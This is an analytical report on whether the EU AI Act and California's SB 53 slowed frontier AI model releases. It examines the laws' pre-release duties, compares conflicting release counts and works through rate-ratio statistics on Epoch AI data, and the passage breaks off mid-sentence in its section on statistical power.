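# Frontier AI model releases before and after the EU and California transparency laws

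## What do the two laws require before a release, and since when?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them on very large amounts of computing power and then release them by letting outsiders use them through an app, through a programming interface (API) or as a download. Two laws now impose duties on these releases. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026.

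Both transparency laws require developers to document, publish or report information, but neither makes a release wait for official approval. A gating rule, by contrast, prohibits a developer from releasing a model, or requires its withdrawal, until an authority agrees, so delay is part of the design. A transparency law can slow releases only as a side effect, for instance because the testing behind a report takes time. To look for such a slowdown in the record of releases, one needs to know what each law requires and by what date.

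### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and its provisions apply in stages, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended it. The provisions relevant here cover general-purpose AI models, which display significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. *EU AI Act*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the official guidelines add a threshold of more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) used in training, which frontier models exceed many times over.

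The duties fall on the "provider", the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also apply to companies outside the EU that place models on the Union market, which means first making them available in the Union by any route, including APIs, downloads and cloud services. The trigger is therefore availability in the EU, even if the model has already been released elsewhere. A company could launch a model in the United States and hold it back from Europe for a month, and a table of worldwide release dates would not show the delay.

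Every provider owes four things under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, consolidated to July 2026:

- technical documentation of the model, covering how the provider trained and tested it and what the evaluations found;
- information for companies that build the model into their own products, so that they understand its capabilities and limits;
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect rights that copyright holders have reserved;
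- a public, "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

Article 53 does not require any of these duties to be met a set time before release. Providers send the technical documentation to the AI Office or a national authority only on request. Open-source models with public weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry "systemic risk".

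The Act's heavier tier, which is the one that matters for frontier releases, covers models with "systemic risk". This means a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the Union market and can spread at scale along the value chain. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than a total of 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model on other criteria. The experts who chaired the drafting of the accompanying Code of Practice assumed that the tier would cover about 5 to 15 providers, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. They also warned that the compute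 threshold was becoming outdated, with estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

*Article 52*, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A company planning a training run of 10^26 operations knows well before the model is finished that it will meet the condition, so the two weeks can begin and end long before release. The provider may include arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects them, the model stays in the tier with heavier duties. The procedure does not prevent the provider from releasing the model while the Commission reviews the notification.

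The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 55* sets out those heavier duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. Some of these duties, such as mitigating risks, require more than disclosure. The Act still counts as a transparency law as defined above, because no official has to approve the result before the model is released.

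### What the Code of Practice fixes in time

The Act leaves timing mostly open, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills much of that gap. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025, as the law firm AKD records in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence that they have met the law.

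Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company releasing a model with systemic risk starts with a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for judging and handling risk. The company must confirm the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission under Article 52, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Confirmation means only that the Framework has the approvals required by the company's governance procedures, and the Code does not require the AI Office's approval. The company must give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of confirmation, so a company that used every day allowed would hand over its Framework about a week before release. Because the Framework covers the company's models in general, on a natural reading the two-week deadline would mainly affect a company's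 first covered release.

The full risk assessment, which signatories must carry out before placing a model on the market, takes more work. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable using criteria they wrote themselves. If the risks are not acceptable, they add safeguards and start the assessment again. They don't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that still apply. This process can delay a release, but the company conducts it and decides when it is finished.

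The results go into a Model Report. Under Measure 7.7 of the Code, the AI Office must have access to that report by the time the model reaches the market. The company may provide the full report up to 15 business days (three weeks) after launch if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must justify treating the risks as acceptable and describe how the model changes the wider risk landscape. The extension's stated purpose is to "facilitate the placing on the market of a model", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the report is a permit to enter the market.

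The required order is stricter for updates in one respect. When a deliberate change to a model, such as further training or access to new tools, undermines the earlier justification, the company must finish both the new assessment and the updated report before making the change available. For its most capable models, it must also provide a new report at least every six months, with some exceptions, including one for companies that will release a more capable model in less than a month. Incident reports have separate deadlines, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. These deadlines start running after something has gone wrong and are unrelated to launch dates.

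### California's SB 53

SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, as the law firm Goodwin recounts in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency.

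California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets one threshold for training compute and another for revenue. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to large frontier developers.

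A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, handles the risks of using its models internally, and reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. "Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

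The duty tied to release is the transparency report, which a frontier developer must publish by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an older one. Every frontier developer's report must include a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and output types, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card or model card, the technical write-up that developers often publish with a new model, is enough if it contains all this information. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, but access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model does not count, so a company can give outside testers access before its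 report is ready.

Other duties run on separate schedules. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

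Only large frontier developers face penalties under SB 53, of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The top EU fine for these models is 3% of global annual turnover, which would be $15 million for a company right at California's $500 million threshold. A company can also be penalized under SB 53 for failing to comply with its own framework. If it has promised there to finish certain tests before deployment, it can no longer skip them without changing the framework and publishing its reasons.

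California's legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law therefore adds less than its list of duties suggests for a company that was already publishing a framework and system cards in 2024.

### No approval step, with one qualification

Neither law requires approval before a release. In California, a company may publish its report and release the model at the same time, and the statute doesn't require any office to read the report first. In the EU, a company notifies the Commission, gives the AI Office its documents, and releases the model once it has completed its own process.

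The EU's duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to request information and access to models, require safeguards, issue fines, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to its AI Act help desk. An order to withdraw a model until the Commission was satisfied would be gating in the full sense. But it would apply to one model, after the Commission had found a reason to act, and the Commission says its first choice is technical dialogue with the companies. The procedure for a release that nobody has challenged is the same as it was in July 2026.

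### Which date is "the" start?

The laws came in gradually, and at least six dates could serve as the dividing line between releases before and after them. The Official Journal date in the table comes from SpringLex's copy of *Article 111*, and the effective date of SB 53 comes from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

| Date | Event | What changed for a developer |
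|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | The Official Journal publishes the adopted AI Act (in force 1 August 2024) | The coming duties are certain, but none applies yet to general-purpose models |
| 10 July 2025 | Publication of the Code of Practice | Developers can see the detailed steps and deadlines |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | New models on the EU market must comply, without Commission enforcement |
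| 29 September 2025 | Governor Newsom signs SB 53 | California's duties are certain, but not yet in force |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | A transparency report is due before or with each new frontier model |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | Fines, restrictions and recalls become possible in the EU |

The most natural dates for dividing releases into before and after are 2 August 2025, when the EU duties took effect, and 1 January 2026, when the California duties did. These dates are only 152 days apart, and both laws apply mainly to the same few companies. A slowdown in spring 2026 could therefore come from either law or both, and its timing alone would not be enough to determine which. August 2026, when the EU could begin imposing fines, is another possible dividing date if duties without penalties change little. However, by early October 2026, there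 were only about two months of releases after that date to study.

Companies can also react before a law applies. Those that sell in California had 94 days between the signing of SB 53 and its first day in force, which they could have used to prepare their reports or release a model early. The EU gave companies a more concrete reason to launch early. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Article 111*, and the amendments of July 2026 left that deadline in place. Models launched there from 2 August 2025 onward had to comply immediately. If any company hurried a launch to catch the earlier date, there would be unusually many releases in the months before August 2025 and unusually few in the months after, with no lasting drop in releases. Some models on sale in Europe today therefore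 have no such duties yet, and these are the same models that were released there before the law applied.

### What a before-and-after comparison measures

The simplest way to look for an effect is to count releases over equal periods before and after a chosen date. This gives the change in release cadence, which is how often models come out. The quantity of interest is regulatory drag, the delay or reduction in releases that the law caused compared with what would have happened without it, known as the counterfactual. Because the law did pass, researchers can't observe the counterfactual and have to estimate it.

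The drag from a law is C − A, where A is the number of releases after the law's date and C is the number there would have been in that period without the law. A before-and-after comparison measures B − A, where B is the number of releases before the date. The two results agree only if releases would have continued at exactly the old pace without the law. In an invented example, developers make 20 releases in the year before a law and 24 in the year after. If they would have made 30 without the law, it reduced releases by six. If they would have made 22, the same counts mean there were two more releases than there would have been without it.

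C differs from B when there is a confounder, meaning another cause that changed over the same months and also affects releases. New data centres let companies train more models, a rival's launch may lead a company to release sooner, and a security incident may delay a release for weeks. A before-and-after count will tend to hide any slowdown the law causes if other causes are speeding up releases, and to overstate it if they are slowing releases down.

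How a law slows releases also affects whether a count can detect the slowdown. Suppose a law delays every release by 15 days and changes nothing else. Developers who would have made 24 evenly spaced releases a year make about 23 in the first year, because the last one slips into the next year. From the second year on, they make 24 a year again, with the same typical gap between releases as before the law, even though every model still arrives 15 days late. A count is much better at detecting a law that makes companies cancel models or space them further and further apart.

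## What counts as a frontier release, and why do published counts disagree?

Counting releases before and after a law requires a rule for what counts as one release. Investors, bloggers and small companies have published counts using their own rules, and their figures for 2026 work out to between about 17 and about 240 frontier releases a year.

### The published counts

*The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a newsletter article, provides the best-documented count. It covers flagship text and reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Models from the same family that come out on the same day count as one release. The article treats its 23 releases for 2026 as a half-year total, but they run to 16 July, so the yearly pace is about 43 rather than 46.

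SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), a hobby-scale analysis, counts 44 releases from five developers between early 2023 and June 2026. It concludes that Anthropic and OpenAI sped up their releases while Google, Meta and DeepSeek did not. Its stated rule is to count only new flagships and major version changes and to exclude "point releases", but it applies the rule loosely, since its own examples include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

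*From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (Keenable, 2026) counts much more broadly, listing 223 releases from ten developers. Software generated the report from one individual's online tracker, and Keenable does not vouch for its accuracy. Two investors used the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The investment firm ARK gives the median number of days between releases, and Tunguz (2026) gives a monthly total for the major developers.

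| Count | What it covers | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARK | Median interval, Artificial Analysis data | 37.5 days | 13.5 days | 17 days | 11 days (early 2026) |
| Segreto | Flagships, seven developers (average interval) | 8 (38 days) | 12 (29 days) | 24 (14 days) | 23 to 16 July (8 days) |
| SwiftAlerts | Flagships and major versions, five developers | – | – | – | 17 in the year to June |
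| Keenable | Public frontier language models, ten developers (average interval) | 21 (17.4 days) | 55 (6.6 days) | 84 (4.3 days) | 55 to 31 July |
| Tunguz | All major-developer models, Artificial Analysis data | – | – | About 20 a month from November | About 20 a month |

Twenty models a month is one every day and a half, while ARK's figure is 11 days for roughly the same period, using the same company's data. The two investors must be counting different things, because the median of a set of intervals is never more than twice their average, so the difference between a median and an average can't explain a gap this large.

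The counts also disagree about whether releases are speeding up. Segreto's average interval between releases fell every year, while ARK's median interval rose between 2024 and 2025. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, counts 6 substantive frontier releases in the last quarter of 2025 and at least 12 in the next quarter, when SB 53 took effect. Tunguz finds a flat trend from November 2025 onward. Digital Applied also describes about three launches a week, or nearly 40 a quarter, which doesn't fit well with its own quarterly counts.

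Some of the disagreement comes from errors. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes a table of models with release dates and capability scores, lists Meta's Muse Spark under 8 April 2026, but Segreto and SwiftAlerts both state that Meta had shipped no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark a higher score than DeepSeek's V4 Pro from the same month, yet SwiftAlerts counts DeepSeek V4. Release dates are also unreliable. DemandSphere (2026), which tracks 42 models, corrected six of them in one audit in April 2026.

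### Choices that change the count

Epoch's table, which has one row per model version, can be used to show how much a total changes when only the counting rule changes. The totals below were calculated from those rows for this report, and Epoch did not publish them.

The table has 17 rows for OpenAI in 2025, but they fall on only 10 different days because several models often launched together. Excluding gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights that OpenAI released alongside its main line, leaves 9 days. Excluding two days when OpenAI added only a "Pro" version of an existing model leaves 7, and excluding the small o3-mini leaves 6. OpenAI therefore released a model every 21 days on average if every row counts, or every 61 days if only those 6 launch days count.

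A workable compromise is to count release events, each defined as one developer releasing one or more models on one day. A family of three sizes then counts once, and nobody has to decide which model is the flagship. That decision is difficult for Google's releases. SwiftAlerts describes Google as releasing models rapidly in spring 2026, while Segreto describes it as slowing down that year. Epoch's table shows three launches of Google's Gemini models in the first half of 2026, only one of them in the larger Pro line, so whether Google appears to have slowed down depends on whether the lighter Flash models count.

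Counting release events leaves open whether to include snapshots, which are dated versions of a model released under the same name. In 2025 Google released three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of Gemini 2.5 Flash, each on a different day. Six of the seven came out between 31 March and 17 June, shortly before the EU duties began. Counting snapshots produces a burst of Google releases in those months, whereas counting only new names gives two releases. In a comparison of releases before and after August 2025, this choice could create or remove an apparent slowdown.

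Developers also release models in stages, first to selected customers or as a "preview" and later to everyone. Epoch AI includes models before general release. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Gemini 3 Pro as "Preview", dated 18 November 2025. This suits a study of the laws, since both tie their duties to a model's first availability to customers, whatever the developer calls the launch. A count based on general availability would date some releases weeks after the legal deadline.

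The choice of developers affects the count as much as the choice of models. Keenable's source lists 32 releases from the French company Mistral and 27 from Anthropic, while Segreto leaves Mistral out. LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity* is much broader, with 470 dated models, some far too small to fall under SB 53 or the heavier EU duties. Its monthly totals range from 10 in January 2026 to 59 in September, so readers could learn little about the largest developers by comparing single months.

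The strictest option is to count only models that take the lead. Using one benchmark index, Keenable found that the average interval between new leaders (over the last five) fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. In the first seven months of 2026, total releases exceeded the previous year's pace. *The AI Colander* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that the average leader keeps its place for 41 days. Counting new leaders is closer to what most people mean by progress at the frontier, but a law could delay many other releases without changing when new leaders arrive.

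### Pooled and within-developer intervals

Most of the dramatic figures are pooled intervals, the days between consecutive releases by any developer in a group. Within-developer intervals are the days between consecutive releases by the same developer. Pooled intervals can get shorter while within-developer intervals get longer, or the reverse.

If five developers each release a model every 100 days, the average time between releases across all of them (the pooled interval) is 20 days. If five more developers join at the same pace, the pooled interval falls to 10 days, although no developer has sped up. In general, if the developers' individual average intervals are g₁, g₂ and so on, the pooled interval is 1 ÷ (1/g₁ + 1/g₂ + …), so every new developer lowers it.

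Pooling can also hide a slowdown. If a law lengthened the first five developers' intervals from 100 days to 150, and five newcomers also released a model every 150 days, there would be ten releases every 150 days. The pooled interval would fall from 20 days to 15, even though every established developer had slowed down.

Actual releases from July 2026 show the same thing. Epoch's table lists releases by xAI on 8 July, OpenAI and Meta on 9 July, Thinking Machines on 15 July and Moonshot on 16 July. The pooled intervals between these releases are one, zero, six and one days. Measured from each developer's own previous release, the intervals are 82 days for xAI, 65 for OpenAI, 92 for Meta and 34 for Moonshot. Thinking Machines had no earlier model in the table.

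Segreto calls this a composition effect and gives separate figures for each developer. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35. Both developers sped up, but to about one release a month rather than one every eight days. Epoch's data up to mid-July 2026 also gives 29 days for Anthropic. For OpenAI, it gives 31 days if every release event counts, and 51 if the count excludes days when OpenAI released only GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano or the lower-scoring GPT-5.5 Instant. Measuring each developer separately removes the effect of new entrants, but the intervals still depend on which models count.

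### Epoch's table as a record of releases

Epoch built the table to measure capability, combining results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports 59 benchmarks and 264 scored models, none of them from before 2023. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch uses a model's best result on each benchmark across different settings. However, it combines results only for versions with the same name and release day, so snapshots have their own rows.

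The four-benchmark rule means that some releases never appear. The edition that uses data from 1 September 2026 has no row for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview or for xAI's Grok 4.1, although xAI published a model card for Grok 4.1 in 2025. Epoch AI aims to cover as many models as possible, especially those that may be at the frontier, and says that it is most likely still trying to obtain more scores for any model that is missing. This delay biases before-and-after comparisons towards finding a slowdown, because the most recent months, which fall in the "after" period, are the most likely to lack models that Epoch will add later.

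Blank cells can also lower the count of releases made after SB 53 took effect. The table lists no organisation for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Gemini 3.5 Flash, both released in 2026 after that date, so filtering the spreadsheet for Google would omit them.

The dates also need checking. Epoch AI dates Grok 3 to 9 April 2025, when it reached xAI's API, but xAI had launched it in February. The table therefore shows a 118-day interval since the previous xAI row, Grok-2 in December 2024. Using the February date would shorten that interval by at least 40 days and lengthen the next one by the same amount. GPT-4 Turbo has "Nov 2023" in its name but a release date of 25 January 2024. Elsewhere in its data, Epoch has separate columns for a version's release date and its publication date, so readers can check the gap between the two for many models. Even correct dates can split one launch into two release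 events, as with Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, which fall on consecutive days.

Scores change between editions because Epoch recalculates them all together when new results come in. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.99 in one edition and 153.06 in the September 2026 edition. Anyone who defines "frontier" by a minimum score has to stick to one edition, or models near the cutoff will move in and out of the count.

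Epoch does not treat every row as a comparable event. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) runs its analysis on several selections of models, including one limited to the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. Despite these faults, the table remains the most useful public source for this comparison. It covers the years before and after the laws in a single format, and anyone can apply a different rule to the same rows.

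### Changes that nobody announces as a release

A model can also change after its release, under the same name and without any announcement. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much companies disclose about such changes. It defines a silent update as an undisclosed change to a deployed AI system that materially affects what users experience. The company may have trained the model further, or it may have changed the hidden instructions that accompany each request, a safety filter, or the routing that decides which model answers.

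Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions, such as whether customers can fix an exact version and whether the public change log describes changes in behaviour. They also assessed seven companies that host other developers' models. The evidence came from public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence without rescoring.

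The nine developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Eight kept a change log, but most logs covered new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) documented behaviour changes in particular versions, and two flagged changes relevant to safety. None of the seven developers with a comparable chatbot disclosed which dated model version it used. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one tested in the published safety evaluation.

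The paper's clearest example is deepseek-chat, a name that customers use to reach DeepSeek's model through its API. Over nineteen months, that name pointed to ten successive releases. DeepSeek listed them in its release notes, so they were not silent by the paper's definition, but customers got a different model each time without changing their code. Epoch's table has five rows for DeepSeek's general V2 and V3 models over the same months. The same work can therefore count as one model, five or ten, depending on the source.

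The study measures disclosure, so it doesn't estimate how many silent updates took place. It also covers a single period, so it can't show whether silent updates became more common after August 2025. Abraham and Bucknall leave tracking over time to future work.

### Why a law could change labels instead of work

A duty that applies to each new model gives developers a reason to label fewer releases as new models. For example, a developer that used to release six improvements a year, each as a new model, might respond to the law by releasing three as new models and three as updates to existing ones. A count of new model names would fall by half, though users would get the same six improvements on the same dates.

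Calling a release an update does not automatically avoid the rules, since SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice also cover major changes to existing models. But the developer makes the first judgement about how big a change is. Abraham and Bucknall found that governance frameworks use terms such as "material" and "substantial" change without clear thresholds for behaviour. The Commission's guidelines give an indicative threshold in computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. The EU's later deadline for older models gives developers another reason to call a release an update, if the updated model still counts as the older one.

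Developers might also respond by grouping launches. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports safety results for several variants, so adding a variant to a joint launch may require little extra paperwork. A developer that held back its small models to launch them with the flagship would release the same number of models in fewer release events.

Trackers rely on developers' labels. *Visual Reference for Frontier Large Language Models*, a chart on the forum LessWrong, explicitly separates new models from updates mainly by how developers describe and market them. These labels are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. DeepSeek's V4 Pro gained about six ECI points between April and August 2026 without a new version number. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash got a new version number but scored 0.3 points below Gemini 3.5 Flash, well within the margin of error.

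Developers have a commercial incentive not to hide improvements in updates, because a new version number draws attention. Segreto attributes part of the recent speed-up to developers releasing smaller improvements instead of saving everything for an annual flagship. This raises the count, and it is also partly a change in how developers package improvements.

So far, developers seem to be giving more of their releases new names. Google released four versions of Flash under the name Gemini 2.5 during 2025, the last of them on 25 September, after the EU duties had begun. Between May and August 2026 it released three under new numbers (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7). Epoch's table has no dated snapshots under an old name from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in 2026, though Epoch may not have tested every version. If developers were relabelling new models as updates, new names should become rarer and snapshots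 more common, while their total stayed about the same. If the laws were delaying the work, the total should fall. Neither count includes silent updates, so the total would also fall if developers replaced announced releases with unannounced changes.

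## Did releases become rarer after August 2025 or January 2026?

Five large American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) made 31 releases in the year before the EU duties began and 36 in the year after. For California's law, the comparable counts are 24 and 26. Releases did not become rarer after either date. But the counts are small, and they don't rule out that these developers would have made moderately more releases without the laws.

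We calculated the counts and statistics below from Epoch AI's table, using the edition with data from 1 September 2026. The counts cover release events, including those with only small models, snapshots or models with public weights, such as Google's Gemma. Google's counts include the two Gemini rows that list no organisation.

### The year before and the year after the EU date

These are the launch days in the two years on either side of 2 August 2025.

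| Developer | 2 August 2024 to 1 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 Aug, 12 Sep, 20 Nov, 17 Dec, 31 Jan, 27 Feb, 14 Apr, 16 Apr, 10 Jun | 5 Aug, 7 Aug, 7 Oct, 13 Nov, 11 Dec, 5 Feb, 5 Mar, 17 Mar, 23 Apr, 5 May, 9 Jul |
| Anthropic | 22 Oct, 24 Feb, 22 May | 5 Aug, 29 Sep, 15 Oct, 24 Nov, 5 Feb, 17 Feb, 16 Apr, 28 May, 9 Jun, 30 Jun, 24 Jul |
| Google | 24 Sep, 11 Dec, 21 Jan, 5 Feb, 12 Mar, 31 Mar, 17 Apr, 6 May, 20 May, 5 Jun, 17 Jun | 25 Sep, 18 Nov, 17 Dec, 19 Feb, 3 Mar, 2 Apr, 19 May, 21 Jul |
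| Meta | 24 Sep, 6 Dec, 5 Apr, 6 Apr | 8 Apr, 9 Jul |
| xAI | 12 Dec, 9 Apr, 24 Jun, 9 Jul | 19 Sep, 17 Feb, 17 Apr, 8 Jul |

The table below shows the total days, with the number of models in brackets. The two right-hand columns are for the SB 53 comparison.

| Developer | Year before EU date | Year after EU date | 1 Jan to 13 Aug 2025 | 1 Jan to 13 Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9 (13) | 11 (20) | 7 (13) | 6 (11) |
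| Anthropic | 3 (5) | 11 (11) | 3 (4) | 7 (7) |
| Google | 11 (13) | 8 (9) | 9 (10) | 6 (7) |
| Meta | 4 (4) | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) |
| xAI | 4 (4) | 4 (4) | 3 (3) | 4 (4) |
| Total | 31 (39) | 36 (46) | 24 (32) | 26 (32) |

The total rose only because Anthropic went from 3 release events to 11. The other four developers together went from 28 to 25. These counts are inconsistent with a law that slowed all five developers equally, but they could be consistent with one that slowed the other four while Anthropic was expanding quickly.

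Google's drop from 11 launch days to 8, which looks like the best candidate for a slowdown, comes from days when it released only snapshots. There were five such days in the earlier year and one in the later year. Excluding them, Google's count rises from 6 to 7. In July 2026, Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) said that Google had "almost looked quiet" next to Anthropic and OpenAI. By then, Google had gone 63 days without a release in Epoch's table, a shorter gap than the 100 days from 17 June to 25 September 2025.

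Meta's fall from 4 events to 2 is even weaker evidence, because two of the four earlier events are the Llama 4 launch, for which Epoch gives two dates.

The rate ratio is the release rate after a date divided by the rate before it, so a ratio of 1 means no change. The next table shows how much the ratio depends on choices about which careful people could disagree.

| Counting rule | Year before | Year after | Rate ratio |
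|---|---|---|---|
| Release events | 31 | 36 | 1.16 |
| Models | 39 | 46 | 1.18 |
| Events with at least one new model name | 24 | 35 | 1.46 |
| Events, without Anthropic | 28 | 25 | 0.89 |
| Events, without the two rows that name no organisation | 31 | 34 | 1.10 |
| Events, with both years starting on 9 August | 33 | 34 | 1.03 |
| Events, with extra OpenAI models from its own log | 33 | 40 | 1.21 |

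The last row is a check on gaps in Epoch's table. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of changes to its API, includes language models on days when the table has nothing from OpenAI. There are at least two in the earlier year (o1-pro and codex-mini) and four in the later year (GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex and the API version of GPT-5.3 Instant). Adding them raises both totals and slightly raises the ratio, so at least for OpenAI, counting the missing models does not reveal a slowdown.

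The ratio falls below 1 only when Anthropic is excluded, which is hard to justify because both laws apply to Anthropic as much as to any other developer.

### Why the California comparison uses the same months

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the last release in Epoch's table is dated 13 August, the 225th day of the year. If the baseline is the 225 days just before the law, from 21 May to 31 December 2025, releases appear to have become 37% more frequent, rising from 19 release events to 26.

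Most of that increase disappears when the comparison uses 1 January to 13 August of the previous year, which had 24 events against 26 in the later period. Developers release more in some months than in others. In the two years covered above, there were 2 release events across both Januaries and 11 across both Aprils. A window from late May to December leaves out April, while one from January to August includes it. Comparing the same months ensures that both periods include the same holidays and the busy spring.

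The drawback is that the baseline is older. Almost all of the 2025 window precedes both the EU duties and SB 53, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the two laws and everything else that changed in a year. The EU duties applied without SB 53 for 152 days, from 2 August to 31 December 2025. The five developers made 13 releases in that period, compared with 10 in the same days of 2024. SB 53 has never applied without the EU duties.

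### How much of the difference could be chance

The two years would probably have had different release counts even if nothing had changed in August 2025. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying rate ratios that fit the counts reasonably well. The calculation for the EU date follows.

1. Divide the counts: 36 ÷ 31 = 1.16. Both periods have 365 days, so they need no adjustment for length.
2. Take the natural logarithm, which puts a halving and a doubling at equal distances from "no change": ln(1.16) = 0.150.
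3. Compute the standard error of that logarithm: √(1/36 + 1/31) = 0.245.
4. Go 1.96 standard errors either way: 0.150 ± 0.480, which is −0.331 to 0.630.
5. Convert back from logarithms: 0.72 to 1.88.

The true change in the release rate may therefore be anywhere from a 28% fall to an 88% rise. The same calculation for SB 53 gives a ratio of 1.08, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.89.

Step 3 relies on the Poisson assumption, that launches occur independently at a steady average rate. Under that assumption, a count typically differs from its expected value by about the square root of that value. If 31 releases are expected in a year, the actual count will typically be about √31, or 5.6, higher or lower, and two such years will typically differ by about 8. The observed difference of 5 is smaller than that.

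AI developers watch each other, so their launches are not fully independent. OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 5 August 2025 and again on 5 February 2026. Over the two years, Epoch's table has five days on which two of the five developers released models, when two or three would be expected by chance. 9to5Mac describes GPT-5.2 as a "code red" release in response to Google's Gemini, but Parameter reports that OpenAI's Fidji Simo said the work had been under way for many months and the code red was not the specific reason for the launch date.

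If one launch triggers another, the pair carries less information than two independent launches, and the interval above is too narrow. There is no sign of a large problem in the monthly counts, which average 2.8 over the 24 months with a variance of 2.3, slightly below the 2.8 that the Poisson assumption predicts. One reason may be that developers usually need some weeks between their own launches, which offsets the clustering between rivals. But 24 months is a short record, and if the true variance were one and a half times the average, the interval would widen to between 0.64 and 2.09.

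### The smallest fall these counts could reveal

An interval that includes 1 is weak evidence that a law had no effect if the same method would also have missed a large effect. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real change of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

With 31 releases in the year before, the smallest fall that a standard test would detect with 80% power is the rate ratio r that solves

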